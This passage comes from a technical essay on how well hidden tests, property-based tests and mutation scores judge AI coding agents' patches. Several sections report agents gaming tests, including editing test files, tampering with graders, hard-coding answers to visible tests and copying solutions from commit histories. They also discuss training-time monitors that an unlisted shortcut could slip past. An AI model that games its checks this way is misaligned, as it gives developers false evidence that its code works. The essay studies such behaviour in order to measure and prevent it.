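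The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Only the functional failures are direct evidence of a defect. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and METR notes that newer ones might do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

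A failed hidden test is also weaker evidence of a later defect than it may appear. A missing `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` would affect nobody if no other code used it. The missing password conversion is a real fault, but it affects only people with numeric passwords, and the program stops with an error the first time they use the feature. The faulty timeout patch may affect fewer people, but they could spend months looking for the cause. A pass/fail reward treats all three the same if a test catches them.

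A test supplies the input that triggers a fault, while users may take years to supply it, or never do so. This is one reason the 19.8% of passing patches that Yu and colleagues rejected can't be compared directly with the 4.5% of merged agent changes that needed a verified fix within 30 days. The two figures also cover different projects and agents, and merged changes have already been through whatever review the project requires.

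These audits show that hidden tests miss faults and reject sound code, but they don't show whether the patches would cause defects later. SWE-bench issues were resolved years ago, so projects don't merge agents' new patches for them, and nobody can count the follow-up fixes. Measuring how well hidden tests predict later defects would require running them on changes that projects merge, then counting the fixes those changes need over time.

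### Overfitting to visible tests

Agents often work with tests they can see, including ones they wrote. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often code that passes such tests fails hidden ones. They had language models write a patch and a test for each of 449 issues. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33.0%).

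They then showed the model its failing test and let it revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Claude got another 22 patches to pass, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. In one example, Django was supposed to display certain values as JSON. The revised patch caught the error for values that JSON can't represent and displayed those values as empty, much as the timeout patch replaces a malformed value with 30. The visible test contained only a valid value, while the hidden test also included an invalid one.

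Hiding the test's contents helped little. When Claude learned only that the patch and test had not yet met the fail-to-pass condition, 8 of the 14 patches it got to pass failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 11 of 16. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. Of the Claude patches that passed them, 5.8% still broke a pass-to-pass test, as did 11.3% of those from GPT-4o. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025 to revise individual patches and involved no training.

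The gap can be much larger when an agent writes a whole program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, the visible tests checked each type of query separately, and the hidden tests combined them. The specification required the combinations to work, so a complete program would pass both sets. Agents passed nearly all visible tests on almost every task, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

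Giving agents more time to search for solutions didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failures to make separate features work together. One agent, by contrast, submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. Both kinds of program would cause trouble later, so the distinction is more useful for explaining the agent's behaviour than for predicting defects.

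### Held-out tests as a way to detect gaming

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting agents that game their tests. They gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by letting the agents read and edit the test files. For each problem, they withheld a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten. They also checked whether the agent had changed the test files and asked language models to judge the submitted code.

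The comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using models from 2025. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one withheld test. Human review found that seven of these had gamed the tests and three used shortcuts that worked only on some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

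Those four are false alarms when the goal is to detect cheating, but correct detections when the goal is to predict defects, since a program that misses an unusual case may well need fixing later. Withheld tests also miss some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts passed every test, visible and withheld, because the problems' test cases didn't cover enough kinds of input. A random split gives both sets roughly the same gaps, so withholding some of the cases can't reveal a fault that the full set would miss.

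Withheld tests added little to the language-model judges. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. However, the two agents used to compare judges produced only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers mostly examined submissions that some method had already flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in large projects. They later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but with a single judge and without the withheld tests, so it is unknown how much those tests would add for newer agents.

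Later work has looked at longer tasks. *SpecBench* shows that withheld tests can reveal a great deal when they combine features in new ways instead of repeating the kinds of cases the agent has seen. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined attempts to game the grader on 20 tasks that take agents hours. Agents made an attempt in at least one run on 15 of the tasks, but none of the exploits earned a reward. The attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent would have a strong incentive to repeat one that succeeded.

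### Training against hidden tests

The Qwen Team's experiments in *The Verification Horizon* are more direct evidence about training. The team first tried to remove tasks with unreliable tests. It built a judge, a language model that could explore the project and run commands, to decide whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. On tasks that people had labeled, the best version scored 81 out of 100 for matching tests to instructions and 91 for clarity. (The score is F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds.)

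Tasks that the agent never solved were much more likely to be flawed. After training on the filtered tasks, a model did better on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. But the filter would probably keep the timeout task, because its instructions are clear and a test for the missing key matches them exactly. The task lacks a test for malformed values, which the instructions don't mention.

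The team also measured how often its agent took various kinds of shortcut and how often those runs passed. The overall pass rate was 60.0%.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
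| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the low pass rates in the first five rows as a sign that such precautions had made these shortcuts less rewarding. That is plausible, but agents may also turn to shortcuts when a task is hard, which would lower the pass rate even if the shortcuts helped. Difficulty can't easily explain why runs that retrieved the solution passed more often than average.

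The next experiment added a monitor that checked the agent's commands, network use and file edits during training for known kinds of shortcut. When the monitor found one, the training program reduced the reward. At intervals, another model reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. As noted earlier, passes that triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of runs, while passes that didn't, which the team calls "clean", rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

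The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of each pair of figures, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Someone who looked only at hidden-test results would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, even though more than two fifths of its passing runs used a shortcut.

"Clean" means only that the monitor found nothing. Because the same monitor shaped the training reward, an agent that learned a shortcut missing from the list would be rewarded for it and counted as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but an independent check of the final runs would be stronger evidence. A clean run can also contain an ordinary bug, such as the one in the timeout patch.

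### Guessing and leakage

An agent can't copy expected answers from a hidden test, but it can still guess what the test covers. If the task is to return 30 when a timeout is missing, the agent can guess that a hidden test will remove the key and expect 30. Over thousands of tasks, it can also learn that hidden tests usually cover the requested change and seldom cover malformed input. Code written for those expectations will pass most hidden tests, including tests for projects the agent has never seen.

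Tests from public projects may not be hidden from the model. OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that every leading model it examined could reproduce the developers' fix or specific details of the issue for some tasks, presumably from its training data. On one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, and its reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Models can also find answers during an episode. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories.

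The reward itself also leaks information. If an attempt has probability *p* of passing, learning whether it passed conveys at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information about the tests. This is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when *p* is 0.95. For most of their training, Kim and colleagues adjusted tasks until the agent solved about half of its attempts, because a mixture of successes and failures gives the training algorithm the most to learn from. At that pass rate, each result can also reveal the most about the hidden tests.

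A pass/fail result gives only one bit of information, but training uses many such results. Kim and colleagues used about 300 tasks in each training round and made 200 updates, each based on 256 attempts, or roughly 170 attempts per task. The agent never sees a test, but training strengthens whatever distinguishes passing attempts from failing ones, whether or not it makes the code more correct. Wu and colleagues argue that once pass/fail results have been used to choose a patch, the same tests can no longer serve as unseen evidence that the patch works.

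Suppose four of eight attempts at the timeout task use the one-line fix and four catch every exception. If no hidden test contains a malformed value, all eight pass. Training then favors neither version, unless a length penalty separates them. If a hidden test includes `"300s"`, the four faulty attempts fail and training discourages them.

To measure whether an agent has improved, a developer therefore needs separate tests on tasks outside the training set, with results that aren't used to adjust the reward. But if those tests come from the same kind of pull request, they will tend to leave out the same inputs. Replacing them regularly would limit leakage but wouldn't add the missing input `"300s"`. Someone has to write a test for that input, or a program has to generate it.

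## Property-based tests

A property-based test can expose the faulty timeout patch even if nobody thought of a value such as `"300s"`. The test writer states a rule that should hold for all inputs of some kind, and a library generates inputs and checks the rule on each one.

### From a rule to a small failing input

A property-based test checks whether code follows a rule, called a property, on many generated inputs. For a function that sorts numbers, one property is that no element of the output is smaller than the element before it. A generator supplies the inputs, such as random lists of integers, including empty lists and lists with repeated or negative numbers. Hypothesis, the most popular library of this kind for Python, tries 100 inputs by default. If an input breaks the property, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still fail. A failing list of forty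 numbers may shrink to `[0, 0]`, which a programmer can work through by hand.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind such a test as

∀*x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the function, *P* is the property and pre(*x*) means that *x* is an input *f* is supposed to accept. The test checks only a sample of inputs, so a pass doesn't prove the claim. A failure can also be a false alarm, either because the generator produced an input that *f* never promised to handle or because *f* never promised to satisfy the property.

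A property can also be too weak. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses repeated elements. Its output is always in order, so it passes a test that checks only the order. A test that also checks whether the output has the same elements as the input, including repeats, will catch the bug with an input as simple as `[0, 0]`.

Some kinds of property apply to many programs. A round trip checks that reversing an operation restores the original input. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used one to find a bug in a function for splitting a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should have restored the dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk. An invariant is a condition that every output should meet. The agent found that NumPy, a numerical library, sometimes returned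 negative samples from a distribution that has no negative values. A metamorphic property, such as sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), relates the results of two calls, so a test can check it without knowing the correct result of either.

A test can also compare the code with a reference program that does the same thing. When Naziri and colleagues ran the agent on the job scheduler cronie, it wrote a 92-line model of the scheduler's manual and compared cronie with that model. For a job scheduled every second day starting on Sunday, cronie also listed a run on Monday.

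### Two properties for the timeout patch

Here are two properties of `read_timeout`. The `assume` function discards any generated input that doesn't meet its condition.

```python
def is_integer(s):
    try:
        int(s)
        return True
    except ValueError:
        return False

@given(st.text())
def test_malformed_raises(s):
    assume(not is_integer(s))
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
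        read_timeout({"timeout": s})

@given(st.text())
def test_always_integer(s):
    assert isinstance(read_timeout({"timeout": s}), int)
```

`test_malformed_raises` passes on the one-line fix but fails almost immediately on the faulty patch, because nearly every random string is malformed and the patch returns 30 for all of them. Hypothesis would probably shrink the failing input to an empty string, which exposes the same fault as `"300s"`.

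`test_always_integer` passes on the faulty patch and fails on the one-line fix, which correctly raises an error for malformed strings. A grader that used this property would reward the wrong version. Someone might also infer this property from the patch itself, since code that turns every error into 30 appears meant to always return an integer.

Language models are more likely to write tests that accept a bug when they are shown the buggy code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests passed on it and failed on the corrected code, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was also lower when the models saw the buggy code, at 2.98% compared with 8.51%. These were ordinary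 tests with fixed inputs, but a property inferred from buggy code can also treat the bug as correct behavior.

The alternative is to derive properties from a description of what the code should do. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 25 applications that agents had built from requirements documents. One testing agent wrote its first properties from the document before opening the code, and the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 candidate bugs: 70 found by both, 56 by only the first and 43 by only the second. The bugs that only the first agent found were more often errors in logic or in how the application's state changed, while those that only the second found more often involved unusual inputs.

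A specification helps only with the rules it contains. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote one test for each rule in a specification, and the tests caught all 30 faulty drafts of small functions. When the specification left out the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6.

The request for a default timeout doesn't cover malformed values either, but the project's old code can serve as the reference. Whenever the key is present, the new function should return the same value or raise the same error as the old one. That property would expose the faulty patch, but it would also reject some correct changes, such as a fix that deliberately raises a more specific error.

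### The chance of generating a failing input

Suppose a fraction *p* of generated inputs triggers a fault. Each input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so if the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* inputs triggers it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of inputs trigger the fault, 100 random inputs have a 63% chance of finding it. If only one input in 10,000 triggers it, 100 inputs have a 1% chance, and it takes about 10,000 to reach 63%.

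The value of *p* depends on the generator as well as the fault. For the timeout patch, *p* is close to 1 if the generator produces random text, but zero if it produces only strings of digits, in which case no number of inputs would reveal the fault. A well-chosen generator can make a rare input common. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a fault in an air traffic control simulator that appeared only at an altitude of exactly 14,000 feet. The generator found it because it drew altitudes in whole thousands. If it drew from the 21 multiples of 1,000 between 0 and 20,000, 100 inputs would have a 99% chance of including 14,000. If it drew from every whole number in that range, the chance would be 0.5%.

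For their benchmark, Jing and colleagues planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that generic random inputs rarely trigger. They asked agents to write property-based tests from the documentation. The best model found 83.4% of the faults, and Shukla and colleagues later reached 88% with Claude Opus 5. In a sample of failures, 31% came from using `assume` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the fault, as `assume(is_integer(s))` would in the timeout example. Another 31% came from generators with the wrong range.

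### Real bugs and false alarms

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran the test suites of 40 projects on mutants, which are copies of the code with one small deliberate change. The average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, but projects have far more unit tests, so unit tests detected more in total. According to Canedo's summary, unit tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 detected mutants and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that unit tests missed. Property-based tests caught 76% of the mutants they detected within the first 20 inputs. If a test hasn't found a fault after a few hundred inputs, improving its generator or property will therefore probably help more than running it longer.

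Tests that checked for exceptions or types were among the most effective. That may be because many small changes make a program crash or return the wrong type. The timeout patch does neither on malformed input, so a type check such as `test_always_integer` misses it.

Maaz and colleagues looked for real bugs instead. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, wrote properties for 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 28 valid and 16 worth sending to the maintainers. When they ranked the reports with a stricter scoring guide, 18 of the 21 with top marks were valid. These bugs had survived in released software, so they were latent defects.

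Some of the invalid reports came from the agent guessing what the code was for. It expected every Easter date from the python-dateutil library to be a Sunday and reported a bug when some weren't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar.

Naziri and colleagues later used the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the Clang compiler. Only 9 of 30 sampled test failures were real bugs. The 180 reports they filed did much better. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had made independently. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and the other 68 were awaiting a response. The reports probably did better because people had chosen which failures to report. A training reward has no such step, so each false alarm would directly lower the agent's reward.

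The share of failures that are real also depends on how many bugs the code contains. In the newly built applications that Shukla and colleagues tested, a reviewing model linked 193 of the 204 failures from the document-based tests to a bug. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 5, and people checked only 25 of the candidate bugs, so the figure may be too high. New applications have more bugs to find than mature programs, and a small patch to an established project probably falls between the two.

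### Expectations that move with the fault

A property-based test can run the faulty code with the right inputs and still be unable to fail. Canedo found such a test in the air traffic simulator, where aircraft waiting to land fly a loop shaped like a racetrack. The loop should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turn radius, and the test allowed a 6% deviation. One mutant made the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230, leaving the loop 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function with the aircraft's actual speed.

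The test checks that the measured width divided by the expected width is between 0.94 and 1.06. The fault multiplies both widths by (200/230)² ≈ 0.76, so their ratio doesn't change for any input, and generating more inputs can't expose the fault.

Canedo corrected the test by calculating the expected width from published speeds and procedures. Without any new assertions, the suite then detected 21 of 46 mutants, up from 12. When Canedo instead changed a sound test to read its expected value from the code it was checking, detection fell from 18 of 19 mutants to 14.

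Using a value from the tested code doesn't always do this much damage. Canedo measured six cases, and four together hid only one mutant. The damage was greatest when the borrowed value set the standard for the comparison and the fault changed it in proportion. All six cases come from one simulator, and eight of the nine mutants that the correction recovered had effectively the same symptom. The study is therefore better evidence of the mechanism than of how common it is.

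The timeout patch could go undetected in the same way. Suppose a property requires a network client to wait for the number of seconds that `read_timeout(cfg)` returns. For `"300s"`, the function wrongly returns 30 and the client waits 30 seconds, so the test passes.

### Who writes the properties

If the grader writes the properties and withholds them, the agent can't memorize answers to particular inputs, because the library generates the inputs when the test runs (*Hypothesis-awkward*, 2026). The agent can still learn to exploit weak properties. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property that the output is in order, and a rule that a function must never crash on any string rewards the agent for catching every exception.

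Random inputs also make the reward noisy. If 1% of inputs trigger a fault, a run of 100 inputs will miss it 37% of the time, so about three of eight attempts with that fault will pass by luck. Testing all eight on the same inputs, and drawing new inputs for the next task, would make the comparison fairer.

Model-written properties sometimes enforce rules that aren't in the specification. Haeri and Ghelichi gave a model only a short task description and asked it for property-based tests. The tests caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, but 2 of the 15 test sets also rejected correct code because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which the specification allowed. A grader can remove many such properties by running them on a known correct solution and discarding any that fail. This check would also remove `test_always_integer`, since the one-line fix fails it, but it would keep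 weak properties, because correct code passes them.

When the agent writes the properties, it has much easier ways to pass. It can choose a rule that its code already satisfies, leave awkward inputs out of the generator or take the expected value from its own function. Agents sometimes weaken tests by accident. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a property that passed only because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug. That agent's job was to find bugs, but an agent rewarded for passing its own tests would have a reason to leave the wrapper in place.

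Jing and colleagues ran 30 episodes with a prompt that encouraged cheating and found no signs of it. This is weak evidence about an agent testing its own code, because their benchmark rewards exposing faults in other people's code and checks every test against a repaired version of that code. Developers who want an agent to write properties should reward it for how many mutants the properties detect, not for writing code that passes them.

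### Defects that no property reaches

A property-based test checks code against a rule, so it can't show that the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the maintainers wanted the 30-second default timeout only on test machines, but the request to the agent didn't say so. Any property based on that request will accept the default on every machine, and the mistake may surface only when a production server with no timeout setting starts dropping slow requests.

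Other faults depend on conditions that generated inputs don't control. Jing and colleagues left out faults that involve screen drawing, existing database contents or the order in which network messages arrive. Sometimes the rule is clear, but it's hard to see whether the program follows it. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of cronie that had to exceed one of the program's limits to reveal how cronie had read a line of its configuration.

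Tests run at submission also can't detect failures caused by later changes in the surrounding software. Suppose a deployment tool starts writing the timeout as `"30.0"` a year later. Even the one-line fix will then stop with an error, because `int` doesn't accept a string with a decimal point, and somebody will have to write a follow-up fix. At submission, `test_malformed_raises` would have counted this error as correct behaviour.

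## Mutation testing

An agent usually submits tests along with its code, and those tests can catch faults that other people introduce later. Mutation testing measures this ability by counting how many mutants (copies of the code with one small deliberate change) the tests detect. A high score is much stronger evidence that the tests would catch a future breakage than that the code is correct today, because the method uses the current code as the standard.

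### Making and counting mutants

A mutation tool creates changed versions of the code, called mutants, by applying rules called operators. Common operators replace `+` with `-`, `<` with `<=` or `and` with `or`, change a constant, flip a sign or delete a statement. The tool first confirms that every test passes on the original code, then runs the tests on each mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass.

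The table shows four mutants of the faulty timeout patch and three tests that pass on the patch itself. Common operators produce the first three mutants. The fourth alters an exception handler, which some tools also do.

| Change to the faulty patch | Test: missing key gives 30 | Test: `"60"` gives 60 | Test: `"300s"` gives 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 30` becomes `return 31` | Killed | Survives | Killed |
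| `"timeout"` becomes `""` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `int(...)` becomes `-int(...)` | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| `except Exception` becomes `except KeyError` | Survives | Survives | Killed |

The agent's visible test, in the first column of results, kills one mutant in four, even though its line coverage is 100%. Line coverage measures only whether the tests execute the code, while a mutation score also depends on whether they check the result.

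The score is

mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*),

where *K* is the number of killed mutants, *M* is the number of all mutants and *E* is the number of equivalent ones. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. In the one-line fix, for example, changing the default from `30` to `"30"` has no effect, because `int` turns both into the same number.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so the number of them, *E*, is always an estimate, and that estimate can change the score a lot. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave a language model up to eight attempts to kill each mutant that a project's own tests had missed. In SciPy, a scientific library, the project's tests killed 12,032 of 20,544 mutants, or 58.6%. If every mutant that the model also failed to kill were equivalent,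 the score would be 77.6%.

Some mutants never finish running. For example, a mutant that makes a loop count down instead of up to its limit may run forever, so the tool stops it after a set time. Many tools treat this timeout as a kill, since a developer would notice a program that hangs. Charoosaei and colleagues left such mutants out of the count.

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for every mutant. In *Mind the Gap*, Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) found a median of 236 mutants per file in 45 Java projects. With a 30-second test suite, running that many mutants takes about two hours for one attempt at a task and 16 hours for eight attempts. A grader can save time by mutating only the changed lines or by sampling mutants. But if the true score is 70%, an estimate from 30 sampled mutants has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which could easily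 exceed the difference between two attempts.

### Tests that pin a defect

The third test in the table requires `"300s"` to give 30. It passes on the faulty patch and kills the last surviving mutant, which raises the score from 75% to 100%. But that mutant, with `except KeyError`, is a correct repair because it supplies the default for a missing key and raises an error for a malformed value. The agent therefore gets a higher score for a test that would reject correct code.

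A test that requires an error for `"300s"` earns no credit, because it fails on the unmutated patch and the tool only accepts tests that pass there. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, therefore consider mutation testing inapplicable when the aim is to find a bug in the code being tested. They also give a real example of a test that pins a defect. A Java function should have returned true for two pieces of text with the same contents, but a bug made it return false if they were stored as different types. A model that saw the buggy function wrote a test requiring false.

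Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code, revising them up to six times until they passed. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the developers' version, so they encoded the fault as expected behavior. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the developers' version, and an ordinary test generator would have discarded them for that failure.

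The faults were mutants, so the rates may differ for mistakes that agents make naturally. Of the pinning tests added to a project, 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end of the history studied. Such a test can also hide a defect from people who count follow-up fixes. A developer who narrows the timeout patch's handler will see the test fail, and may conclude that the fallback was intentional and abandon the repair.

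### Mutants and real faults

Mutation scores are useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding the test killed at least one more mutant.

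This coupling existed for 73% of the faults, but it was often weak. When the added test ran no new statements, it killed two more mutants on average, and in 40% of those cases it killed no additional mutants. No suitable mutation operator existed for 17% of all faults. Most of these were wrong algorithms, and some were unnecessary code that had to be deleted.

The timeout fault has the same problem. On the one-line fix, `int(cfg.get("timeout", 30))`, the tests for a missing key and a valid value already kill every non-equivalent mutant that the common operators produce. Adding a test for `"300s"` kills no more mutants, so the suite can score 100% on the correct code without the one test that would catch the faulty version.

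Google has used mutation testing in code review since 2014. It shows developers a few surviving mutants in the code they have changed, at most one per line and seven per file, and lets them decide whether to write a test. It doesn't compute a mutation score. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković et al., 2021) analyzed 14,730,562 mutants from 662,584 code changes at Google. The more often developers had been shown mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it, and the fewer of its new mutants survived. The projects weren't randomly assigned to use mutation testing, but the researchers checked and rejected several other explanations, including the size of the changes.

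Petrović and colleagues also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that had already been fixed. They generated every mutant their operators allowed on the lines affected by each fix, almost 400,000 in total, and ran groups of tests more than 33 million times. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), at least one mutant survived the tests that predated the fix but was killed by the tests added with it. In these cases, mutation testing could have shown developers the gap in their tests before the bug caused trouble. They inspected 50 of the remaining bugs and found 23 that no obvious operator could imitate, including faults in configuration.

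These two studies started from known faults, so they can't show how many surviving mutants point to gaps in the tests where the code is correct. That number is probably large. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) found that only about 2% of the mutants that tests could kill led to tests that revealed a real fault. A developer at Google can ignore an unhelpful mutant, but a reward based on the overall mutation score increases with every mutant killed, including the unhelpful ones.

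### Suite size and coverage

Just and colleagues also compared automatically generated test suites for the same program. For 182 of 194 faults, suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The average chance that the detecting suite had the higher score ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across programs. This is an AUC for ranking test suites by whether they detect a known fault, so it can't be compared with the AUCs for predicting which code changes will need repair.

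However, Just and colleagues didn't control for the number of tests. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and detect more faults simply because it contains more tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) therefore sampled suites of equal size for 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

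Even so, for faults where the difference was significant, the top-scoring tenth of suites detected the fault more often than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. A weak overall correlation can hide such a gain, because most of the improvement may come at the top of the range. In that case, a reward that rises by the same amount for each additional point would give too much credit for gains at the low end.

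Papadakis and colleagues also summarize earlier work that looked directly at later defects. One study found only a weak correlation between mutation score and later bug-fix commits. Another found that mutation scores improved predictions of how many defects remained in a system, while coverage was a poor indicator. This is the closest evidence on whether mutation scores predict later defects, and it suggests that they help a little at best.

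Coverage is the main alternative to mutation testing because it takes much less computation to measure. Jain and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation between coverage and mutation scores across files (about 0.76), but among only the lines that the tests ran, coverage explained about 2% of the variation in mutation scores. In the transaction-checking code of two cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin's tests had higher coverage than Algorand's (98.7% against 90%) but a much lower mutation score (75.85% against 99.7%).

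High coverage combined with a low mutation score can show where tests run code without checking it. Jain and colleagues examined 26 files with coverage above 80% and mutation scores below 20%. The tests for 12 files clearly lacked several assertions, and those for another 7 lacked one particular kind of assertion. The other 7 files were false alarms, caused by mutants of log messages and similar text.

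### Comparing models and comparing attempts

All of that evidence predates tests written by current language models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 models from 2025, running some with reasoning both on and off, for 13 configurations. Each configuration wrote tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, once from the buggy version and once from the repaired one, producing 101,123 tests in total. They calculated mutation scores only for tests written from repaired code. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one.

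They then looked at the relationship in three ways:

| Comparison | Correlation between raw mutation score and bug detection |
|---|---|
| Between models, one average per configuration | 0.863 |
| Random sets of 100 methods, all models pooled | 0.475 |
| Random sets of 100 methods, one model at a time | Weak (below 0.4) for every model |

The raw score divides killed mutants by all mutants of the method, including equivalent ones. Dividing instead by only the mutants in code that the tests ran lowered the correlation between models to 0.493, which was no longer statistically significant. The 0.863 correlation comes from only 13 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

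Unlike Papadakis and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that suite size made little difference. With 3, 5 or 10 tests per suite, the correlation across models between mutation score and bug detection was between 0.70 and 0.83. They think this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas the earlier studies drew suites of arbitrary size from a large pool. Average branch coverage, the share of the code's decision outcomes that the tests exercise, predicted bug detection across models as well as mutation score did (0.861) and takes far less computation. But when the models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests found the bug, even across models.

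For choosing the better of two models to write tests, then, a mutation score is useful. Reinforcement learning usually compares one model's attempts at the same task instead. One common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each attempt's advantage over the others as

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ,

where *R* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task.

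Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the model's general ability, just as it removes the effect of a file's history from a just-in-time score. That ability probably produces the strong correlation across models, since a model that is better at programming should write tests that kill more mutants and catch more bugs. The remaining differences are between outputs of a single model, where Zhao and colleagues found only a weak relationship.

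Their experiment doesn't exactly match this situation because, within each model, they varied which methods were in the set and didn't compare repeated attempts at the same method. Papadakis and colleagues came closer in that respect by comparing equal-sized suites on the same fault, and the correlation was weak there too, though an agent didn't write those suites.

### Training on the score

Researchers have used mutation scores as rewards for models that write tests. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. It rewarded each test for killing mutants that no earlier test had killed, with more weight for mutants in complex code. A test that killed no new mutants received a penalty, which grew as the suite got longer.

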